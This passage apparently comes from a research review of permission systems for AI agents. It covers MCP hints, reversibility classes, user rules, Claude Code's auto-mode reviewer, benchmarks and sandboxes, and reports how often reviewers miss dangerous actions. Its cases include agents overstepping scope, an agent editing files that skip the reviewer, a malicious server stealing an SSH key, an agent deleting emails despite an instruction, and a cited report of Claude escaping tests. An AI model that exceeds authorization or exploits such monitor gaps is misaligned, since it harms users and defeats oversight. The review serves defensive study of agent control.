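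The server's developer writes these hints, and a dishonest developer could label a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files. The specification therefore requires agent software to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the Model Context Protocol project was reviewing the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how software could use an untrusted hint. The project left that decision to each software maker. Honest developers can mislead too, since a tool's description may not match its code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that they disclose side effects and describe only what they have built.

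Many developers leave the hints out. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints for 98,291 tools and found that 26% had none. One publisher lowered that figure by supplying 45% of the tools and filling in all four hints on every one. Among the rest, 47% had no hints. In a smaller random sample, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. The destructive hint matters only for tools that can change something, and just 12.9% of the tools in the larger collection had a destructive hint that applied.

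Agent software mostly ignores the hints. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect models to tools. In 39 of them, a destructive hint had no effect on whether the user saw an approval prompt. Most had no approval step by default. When the researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications, an estimated 60.7% of the pairs would run the tool without enforced human approval.

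If the applications asked about every tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs in which users weren't asked about a destructive tool would fall to 5.4%. But the share in which they were asked about a tool that wasn't destructive would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. The combined share would fall only from 93% to 88%, so the change would mostly replace missing prompts with unnecessary ones. The comparison is somewhat harsh because it includes only tools that the researchers' search program had flagged as suspicious. Ordinary harmless tools might cause fewer prompts.

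### Can the user undo it?

Other schemes sort actions by how much they affect people and how easy they are to reverse. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024) presents one for phone apps, developed in workshops with 12 experts. It defines an action's impact by how involved the user would want to be. The agent could perform a minimal-impact action automatically and should confirm a moderate-impact one with the user, while users would want to perform a significant-impact one themselves.

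Reversibility proved harder to define. In some messaging apps, people can retract a message for only two minutes, and canceling an order is easy until it ships. The final scheme had five levels of reversibility, and the first two annotators to label an action chose the same one only 55.5% of the time. The language models of the time also judged impact poorly. None matched the human rating in more than 60% of cases, and one rated clearing a calculator's empty history as a significant action. Current models are much more capable, but that won't resolve a disagreement between people about what the levels mean.

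Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes for agent tools, each with a suggested rule:

| Class | Can the agent's side restore things? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing changes | Act |
| Restorable | Yes, exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
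| Hard to recover | Only with outside help or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No | Never act without explicit authorization |

They drafted classes for 536 tools with help from AI. Relying on MCP hints would have put 118 of the 481 tools they could compare in a different class. The hints can't mark an action as "compensable", so they have no correct label for a refundable purchase. The draft classes aren't a reliable standard either. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, and agreed with only 75. When he disagreed, he usually thought the action was harder to reverse than its draft class indicated.

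Their experiments explain some of the difficulty. The researchers closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox recovered text typed into a plain box, Safari didn't, and all three lost text from a richer editor. In another test, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited it. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work. Whether someone can undo an action therefore depends on the browser, the backups and what has happened since, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

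The classes didn't reduce prompts either. Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded agent runs. In the runs without an attack, their system would have prompted the user 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on reading and writing. It did stop the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 for the simple rule. But it stopped the other 11 because it treated web requests as possible leaks, which has little to do with whether a user can undo a change.

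A gate can also refuse irreversible actions outright, as Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested. For each change an agent proposes, their system looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse it. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

score(sequence) = min score(step)

An exact reversal can score up to 1, a partial one loses points for what it fails to restore, and an irreversible step scores 0. The gate blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

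The researchers tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but the strongest model did worse in all three settings, and its score in the shop fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Kang and colleagues point out that reversibility doesn't measure what the user authorized. The gate will refuse an irreversible action even if the customer wants it. However, task scores don't directly measure prevented harm, so the gate may have prevented some harm that the scores don't reflect.

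### Matching tools to consequences

The most direct test of categories named after everyday consequences is Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026). Yan first examined whether software could sort tools into these categories, then whether the rules people wrote for them stopped agents from overreaching.

Yan built a program that sits between an agent and an MCP server. When the agent discovers a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and expected inputs, and labels what the tool can do, such as read, send, spend or delete. A tool can have several labels, which the program stores. Whenever the agent calls the tool, the program applies the strictest of the user's rules that match its labels. If the model isn't confident about a label, the program asks the user.

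To check the labels, three people independently labeled 120 tools, which Yan had chosen to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Yan then compared four automatic methods with the human labels:

| Method | All labels correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the tool's details | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Look for words such as "delete" | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Copy the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |
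| Sort into read, write or admin access | 16.7% | 75.8% |

The last method resembles the broad access levels that many online services use. It usually included the right main action but rarely produced the right full set, because each level covers several different actions. The language model was clearly the best of the four. Yan refined the model's instructions on 20 of the tools, and the model then got every label right for 69% of the other 100.

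Yan also simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. These error rates are much lower than those of most gates described so far, but the test is easier. A rule against deletion counts as correct if it stops every tool that can delete, even when the user wants something deleted.

Some of the remaining errors will be hard to catch. Yan had the model label 10 difficult tools ten times each, and five got different action labels on different runs. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the misses only from 14% to 11%, since the model often gave wrong labels with high confidence. Yan didn't test descriptions written to deceive the model and doesn't consider the labels reliable enough to be a security boundary on their own.

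### A tool is not a call

Even a perfect label covers everything a tool can do, so it doesn't show the user what a particular call will do. A database tool that accepts any command can look up one customer or delete the whole customer table. A rule that never allows tools labeled "delete" would block the lookup if the tool has that label, and would let the deletion through if the tool is labeled only "read". Yan's program has this limitation because it labels a tool once and doesn't examine the inputs to each call.

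Waghmare and Sufi class a call by its tool's most serious possible effect, and move it to a milder class only if its inputs match a narrowly defined safe form. Safe inputs can be hard to recognize. A database command that begins with "SELECT" normally retrieves data, but it can call a function that does something else. In their review, an AI suggested classing a browser search tool as having no effect because it overlooked an option to save the results to a file. The group working on MCP's annotations is also considering whether software should determine some of them when a tool is called.

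### A simulated day with an assistant

To test whether consequence rules protect people, Yan recruited US residents who didn't work in software. The 113 people who remained after exclusions each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including buying travel insurance and reading the user's private messages.

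One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, so eight ran automatically and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreaches. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Yan assigned the actions to these categories by hand so that labeling errors couldn't affect the result.

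| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions (97 of 245). After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve or reject each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with model review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

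Participants mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreaches back to the participants, who approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that ran.

### Why the rules couldn't settle it

Yan's list of actions helps to explain why so many people chose "ask":

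| Category | Necessary actions | Overreaches |
|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 1 | 2 |
| Sending or publishing | 3 | 2 |
| Deleting | 2 | 1 |
| Accessing private information | 0 | 2 |
| Outside the four categories | 5 | 0 |

Spending, sending and deleting each included some actions that should be allowed and some that should be blocked, so neither "allow" nor "never" could be right every time. For example, a "never" rule for spending would have blocked the insurance and an unrequested airport lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport.

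On this list, the fixed rules with the fewest errors are "never" for spending and private information and "allow" for sending and deleting. They would have blocked four of the seven overreaches (57%) without prompting the user, nearly the same share as people who approved every action. But the user would have had to book the ride personally, and the rules would have let the assistant announce the user's travels publicly and permanently delete an old work record, which are probably the two overreaches hardest to take back. Participants could not have known to pick these rules, because they had to choose before seeing what the assistant would do.

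Mixed categories are only part of the explanation. Both actions involving private information were overreaches, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any acceptable ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". A general rule may feel too final when people can't foresee which exceptions they will want.

It's also unclear why people who wrote rules were so willing to approve overreach when asked. They approved 67% of the overreaches they saw, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action and 46% in the group with model review. Approval fatigue doesn't fit the results, because the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share. Selection explains part of the difference, since participants who chose "never" didn't see those actions. But even counting every action the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of overreaches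 ran in the rule-writing group. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel the assistant was already under control. The study can't test this, and the three groups didn't differ reliably in how much control they reported.

An action can also overreach here without doing damage. The action people approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call barely changes the comparison, since rule-writers still approved 61% of the remaining overreaches they saw, compared with 32% for people asked to approve each action. The other overreaches were also fairly mild, such as $12 of insurance, and nobody could lose real money or data. People might be stricter with their own bank account, or if they had to live with their rules for a month.

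Not all participants were randomly assigned to the three groups, because Yan later recruited more people only for the rule-writing group, which had ended up small. In the original random sample, the gap between the rule-writers and the people who approved every action was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the later recruits didn't create it, but that sample included only 16 rule-writers. Yan was also the study's only author, and the result depends heavily on which 18 actions the day contained. Yan registered the main analyses in advance, which makes it less likely that the comparison was picked for its result.

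### Fewer prompts and clearer words

With the rules, prompts fell from 18 per person to 10.9. Five of the prompts avoided were for actions, such as checking the travel time to the airport, that fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. The rules participants chose saved each person only about two more. Participants also spent time setting the rules, and their total time wasn't reliably lower than that of people who approved every action. Yan expects the savings to grow with longer use, because people set the rules once. That seems likely, but an "ask" rule will keep producing prompts until the user changes it.

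Categories named after consequences are plausibly easier to understand than technical ones, but the experiment didn't test this because all three groups read the same plain descriptions of each action. Evidence from the phone studies is mixed. Technical labels confused people, but so did broad headings, and "access private information" is a very broad one.

Consequence categories should work best where someone can rule out a whole effect in advance. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that financial firms give each agent a permitted set and a prohibited set drawn from 12 classes of action, ranging from reading data to creating other agents. A firm can sensibly decide that an agent for summarizing case files will never need to move money. A personal assistant is harder to restrict because its user may want it to spend money in the morning but not in the afternoon.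 Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user has asked for, and a spending category covers only what the agent may do.

Better interfaces might persuade more people to make firm rules. Yan suggests showing users examples of what each rule would cover and how often "ask" would interrupt them. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about others. For reversible actions, it could go ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels. That would avoid many prompts, but Waghmare and Sufi's experiments suggest that the software would first need to check that undoing the action works on that user's computer and won't erase anyone else's changes.

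## Can a model that reviews each action do better than fixed categories?

A language model that reviews an agent's actions can use information that a category leaves out, such as what the user asked for and which files a command names, so it can allow one action and block another in the same category. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented system of this kind, and researchers outside Anthropic have tested it too. Published results range from very good to no better than chance, mostly because the tests gave the reviewing model different amounts of information.

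### One action, step by step

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up my old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a project, and teams usually keep copies of their branches on a shared server. The agent lists the branches, picks some that look abandoned, and proposes a command to delete them from the server. In auto mode, as Anthropic documents it, Claude Code then takes up to three steps:

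1. It checks the user's own allow, ask and deny rules, and a built-in list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files.
2. It approves edits to files inside the project folder, apart from a list of protected files such as Claude Code's own settings.
3. It sends everything else, including most shell commands, to a second model, the reviewer.

The deletion command reaches the third step. The reviewer first makes a quick decision to allow or block it, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it chooses to block, it considers the same information again, reasoning in writing before it decides. Anthropic uses a very similar case as an example of what the reviewer should block, because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue.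 After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The first two steps are still category rules, and the reviewer can't correct their mistakes because it never receives the actions they let through. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because they are routine and programmers can check them later in the project's history. That makes sense for source code, but less so for a settings file that another system acts on right away. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a user's own allow rules, even narrow ones, can also let through a destructive option the user didn't foresee. Users can send every shell command to the reviewer instead, but then they have to wait for each decision.

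If a share *s* of the bad actions skips the reviewer, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of the rest, the whole system's miss rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

Even a perfect reviewer can't bring this below *s*.

### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups, and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk the reviewer into a bad decision by claiming, for example, that a branch is its own. It also removes the results that tools return, because an attacker's instructions usually enter through them.

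Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and tool results made the reviewer worse at judging overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions users had clearly asked for.

Removing the results can also remove information the reviewer needs. In the branch example, the agent may have seen a list showing who created each branch, but the reviewer gets only the command with the branches' names, so it can't check whether the branches belong to the user. Claude Code now looks up a few facts of this kind itself, such as whether a push would go to a public repository, but only for particular kinds of command.

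### Anthropic's first error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error measured | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

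The second pass removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare harm is. If these rates held in the earlier example of 1,000 messages, 20 of them harmful, the first pass alone would stop about 19 harmful messages and 83 good ones. Both passes together would stop about 17 harmful messages and only four good ones. A fixed rule would have to either allow all 20 harmful messages or block all 980 good ones. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from different sets of actions, but it shows how much reviewing each action could improve on a fixed rule.

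The 17% is the least certain of these figures. It is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so they exclude any overreach that went unnoticed. The 0.4% is more precise, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls included file reads and edits that skip the reviewer. If they did, the reviewer's own false-block rate would be higher.

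### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project). The agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server, although the user didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of one action as consent to a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

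These are errors of judgment, since the reviewer had the user's exact words and read too much into them. Anthropic's current rules are stricter about what counts as consent. For a force-push, the user has to name both the operation and its target, as in "force-push this branch", so "clean up the repo" isn't enough. The stricter rules should prevent some of these misses, though Anthropic's August announcement doesn't include a new result for the 52 actions.

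In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a big improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, and arguably a step backward for people who carefully reviewed every action. Few people seem to review that carefully, since the 1,053 testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

### Flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it looked at sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live company database, for example, had a severity of 7.

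Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least level 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual sessions had a higher rate of such harm at every severity level Anthropic tested. This is the only published comparison based on harm in everyday work, but it has a serious weakness.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. Suppose ten manual sessions and ten auto mode sessions caused serious harm, and the systems flagged all of them. If the systems also flagged 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were in each group or what share of all sessions they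 represented.

The users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes either. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it and may have been more experienced or have used it for safer projects. It also works only with newer models, which may make fewer mistakes. On the other hand, agents in auto mode can work longer without stopping, which gives them more chances to do harm. The comparison is decent evidence that auto mode didn't greatly increase harm, but it can't show that auto mode cut harm by more than half.

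### Tasks designed to be ambiguous

The first independent test of auto mode produced far worse figures. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the exact targets may not be. The user asks the agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, restart services or delete stored files. Within each of these four types, the tasks vary in how explicit the request is, how many targets it might cover, and whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one.

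Each task had an answer key listing the targets the agent was allowed to change. In one task, the agent could cancel "job-dev-4812-a" but had to leave "job-dev-4812-s" alone. The researchers ran the tasks in isolated environments with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A second model labeled every action that changed something by comparing it with the answer key. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 44.

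| | All actions | Actions that reached the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 253 | 160 |
| Out-of-scope actions let through | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |
| Authorized actions blocked | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 actions were file edits, which skipped the reviewer. Of these, 51 were out of scope, so auto mode would have missed 36% of all out-of-scope actions even with a perfect reviewer.

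The test environments kept their lists of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a file, it edited the list instead. It wasn't trying to get around the reviewer. In many real systems, editing such a list wouldn't delete anything, so the benchmark probably exaggerates this problem. But some companies control their servers through files in a project, and there an edit can have the same effect as a command.

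The reviewer did poorly even on the actions it received. Its false-block and miss rates on those actions add up to 102%, no better than chance. When the request involved a live system, the reviewer blocked more but was no more accurate, and the extra blocks mostly stopped authorized work. Across all actions, the false-block rate rose from 9.2% on test systems to 34.8% on live ones, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

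With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% with no checks at all.

### Why 81% and 17% differ

File edits explain only a small part of the gap, since leaving them out lowers the miss rate from 81% to 70%. Most of the rest comes from differences in the actions tested. Anthropic's 52 actions were dangerous enough for somebody to notice and object. Ji and colleagues counted any change to a target that wasn't in the answer key, and they deliberately gave allowed and forbidden targets similar names. A force-push looks risky in any project, whereas cancelling a forbidden job looks much like cancelling an allowed one.

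The two tests also used different standards. Anthropic's standard was largely what its employees had objected to, while AmPermBench's was a set of rules about tickets, owners and environments, some of which were sometimes missing from the agent's instructions. In the broadest version of the job-cancelling task, for instance, the researchers changed "my stale jobs" to "the stale jobs", but the answer key still permitted cancelling the same jobs. In these tasks, the key contains a limit that is missing from the request, so it isn't quite the mechanical application of each request's limits that Ji and colleagues describe.

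A reviewer's miss rate depends on the actions it is tested on, so neither figure is auto mode's miss rate in general. Ji and colleagues rightly say that their figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's. Their test doesn't show whether the reviewer judged badly or lacked the information to judge well.

### Rules that nobody had stated

Yang and colleagues studied that question in November 2026 by running Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the AmPermBench tasks, each with its own automatic reviewer. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of its agent's out-of-scope actions, as mentioned earlier, while Qwen Code's approved 80% and Codex's approved 93%. None of the three was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorized one.

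Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any earlier tool result. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes deleting a file that belongs to someone else, which is out of scope according to the answer key. But nobody had told the agent or the reviewer that only the user's own files were in scope.

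If poor judgment were the reviewers' main problem, stronger models should have helped. The researchers sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but this doesn't show better judgment, because the stronger model refused to answer every time it was asked for a reasoned decision, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

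Giving the reviewers more facts didn't help much either. Yang and colleagues tested nine models using the same reviewing procedure. On average, the models missed 58% of out-of-scope actions when they received only the request and the tool calls, 62% when they also received tool results, and 59% when the researchers added details such as each target's owner. But false blocks fell from 25% to 16%. A reviewer who knows that a file belongs to a colleague still needs to know whether colleagues' files are off limits.

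A careful person might have guessed that rule, or at least asked. Anthropic also instructs its reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. But applying that strictly would have blocked many authorized actions too, because the agent had to choose many of the authorized targets on its own. Without the missing rule, the reviewer could catch more unauthorized actions by blocking more authorized ones, but it had little basis for telling the two apart.

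### Stating the scope

The researchers then added one statement to each request, giving the environment, the owner and usually the part of the project that the agent could change. It didn't list the allowed targets, so the reviewers still had to work out whether each action fell within the limits. The three reviewers judged the same recorded actions again:

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
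|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the reviewers don't always give the same answer for the same action. In three rounds on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16.

Both kinds of error fell for all three reviewers, although the drop in Codex's false blocks could be chance. Stricter instructions usually reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so this is strong evidence that missing information had caused most of the mistakes. The missing information was a decision about what the agent was allowed to do, which the reviewers could not have found by inspecting the computer.

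Once reviewers had that decision, extra facts became useful. In the common procedure, stating the scope lowered the average miss rate from 58% to 9%. Adding tool results lowered it to 2%, and adding details of the targets lowered it to 1%. Job cancellations show why reviewers needed both the scope and the tool results. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a reviewer can't apply the rule about owners from the command alone. Stating the scope left the miss rate for these actions almost unchanged at 60%, and adding the tool results cut it to 4%.

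This finding conflicts with the design of Claude Code and Qwen Code, whose reviewers don't receive tool results. Anthropic removed them to protect the reviewer from hidden instructions, and in its tests, the results made decisions worse. Both findings could be correct, because Anthropic's tests didn't give the reviewer a clear statement of scope to compare the results with. A safer compromise may be to give the reviewer only specific facts, such as a job's owner, as Claude Code already does for a few commands.

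*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) also found that clearer policy boundaries improved detection and reduced false alarms. Adding examples to the rules raised one model's detection rate from 86.4% to 98.5% and lowered its false alarm rate from 1.12% to 0.37%. The weakest model's detection rate rose from 49.0% to only 65.5%, so clear rules don't fully make up for a model's shortcomings.

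### The errors that remained

When the scope was stated, some of the reviewers' remaining mistakes clearly came from poor judgment or from the rules for turning a judgment into a decision. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. In one round, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorization and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them because they seemed unlikely to do much damage. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

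Someone who cares mainly about harm might find that reasonable, because a small, reversible overreach may do less damage than an interruption. But a user who has just told the agent to leave colleagues' jobs alone presumably expects the reviewer to enforce that instruction.

When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the scope stated, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved less, from 21% to 49%, largely because it kept trying to write to files it wasn't allowed to change. On these tasks, stating the scope worked better than any reviewer because it left no out-of-scope actions to catch.

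Yang and colleagues wrote the scope statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. Real users don't have an answer key, and someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder may not know who owns what. The researchers didn't test partial or mistaken statements. They suggest that the agent ask when the scope is unclear, but they didn't measure how many questions that would take. All the evidence on misses also comes from one deliberately ambiguous benchmark, so stating the scope may help less in everyday work, where requests are often clear enough already.

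Users of auto mode can state some limits once instead of repeating them. The reviewer reads the project's standing instructions and a plain-English description of which servers and repositories the user trusts. It also considers limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". But when a long session fills the model's memory, Claude Code summarizes the earlier messages and may lose that limit. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

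### Commands that don't show their effects

A command's text doesn't always show what the command will do, whether the reviewer is a model or a user reading an approval prompt. For example, "make clean" runs whatever instructions a project's author has stored under that name. In most projects it deletes temporary files, but in an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same command also deletes the source code and the project's history.

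A system called Caper runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It first saves a copy of the agent's working environment, which has no network access. It then runs the command, records which files changed and what the command tried to contact, and gives a model a short report. Caper keeps the result if the model approves. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent what was wrong.

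To test this, the researchers made 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but a harmless tool. They gave one reviewing model different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
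| The same, plus the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects Caper observed | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the reviewer guessed at the actions' effects, it could prevent most of the harm, but it also blocked most of the harmless counterparts. Observing the effects let it tell the harmful actions from the harmless ones. The model was the same throughout, so this is another case where poor decisions came from missing information.

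On the same tasks, Claude Code's auto mode blocked only 3.9% of the safe twins, but harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, not much better than the 71.6% with no checks. When the researchers replaced its reviewer with Caper, harm fell to 6.9%. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model in both cases and a different company's model as the agent, so the 62.7% isn't a fair estimate of how auto mode performs with Anthropic's own models. As reviewers, those models would still have received the same text for a dangerous task and its safe twin, unless the agent happened to reveal the difference.

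Better information didn't help every model equally. Giving a weaker reviewing model the observed effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The added information apparently helped that model approve harmless commands without making it good at recognizing harmful ones.

A trial run is also limited because it shows only what a command did once, and a program that depends on the date or on chance may behave differently the next time. It works only for effects that Caper can undo, which rules out sending an email or making a payment. Caper avoids those effects by cutting off the network, so the reviewer can learn that a command tried to contact a server, but not what the server would have done.

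## What do finer permissions and hard limits add?

A model that reviews actions can misjudge any of them, but an enforced limit doesn't depend on judging each action. An agent with no network access can't send a customer list to a competitor, whether it misread the request, followed a planted instruction or meant to leak the list. This is the best argument for permission categories, and it depends on the category being coarse, because a system that blocks every outgoing message doesn't need to recognize the harmful one.

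The advantage grows when an agent tries more than once. Anthropic's reviewer missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. If an agent made ten such attempts, and the reviewer's mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be

1 − (1 − 0.057)¹⁰ ≈ 0.44

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row, so the chance of a leak before then would be about 16%. Without network access, the chance is zero after any number of attempts, as long as the boundary holds.

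A limit like this interferes with a task only if the task needs what it blocks. An agent can sort files on a disk offline, but it has to be online to answer email.

### How a sandbox works

Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox that uses the operating system's security features, bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. The user sets the boundary in advance by listing folders and internet addresses. When a command tries to open a file or make a connection, the operating system checks it against that boundary. Any program the command starts has the same restrictions, so a harmful script with a harmless name doesn't gain extra access. Commands that stay inside the boundary can run without a prompt.

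A sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) built a malicious MCP server that tried to steal an SSH key, a secret file used to log in to other computers. Without restrictions, the server read the key and sent it out. Blocking the network stopped it from sending the key but not from reading it. Restricting file access as well stopped it from reading the key.

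Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Seeing fewer prompts could make people more effective at reviewing the rest, since the testers in Anthropic's later experiment caught more dangerous commands early in a session than after 50 prompts. But the 84% figure doesn't measure how much harm sandboxing prevents, and a sandboxed agent can still delete the wrong file inside a folder it is allowed to change.

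The boundary may also cover less than users expect. Anthropic warns that the built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while Claude Code's own file tools and any MCP servers run outside it. Users can put the whole program in a container or a virtual machine instead. Even then, an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs because of failures along permitted network paths.

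Sandboxes can also have flaws. Bühler and colleagues use Docker, a common container system, and acknowledge that an attacker could get past their protections by exploiting a weakness in Docker. Michael and Roesner cite a BBC report from July 2026 that Claude had escaped from tests and hacked three organizations.

### An instruction that the agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting emails anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

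*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune article, reports that Yue had tried the same set-up on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. In the real inbox, the agent lost her original instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this to context compaction, the same kind of summarizing that can make Claude Code lose a limit stated in conversation. Fortune, TechBriefly and the database all rely on what Yue reported, but their accounts of the damage differ. Fortune reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, TechBriefly that it deleted more than 200 emails, and the database only that it tried to delete emails.

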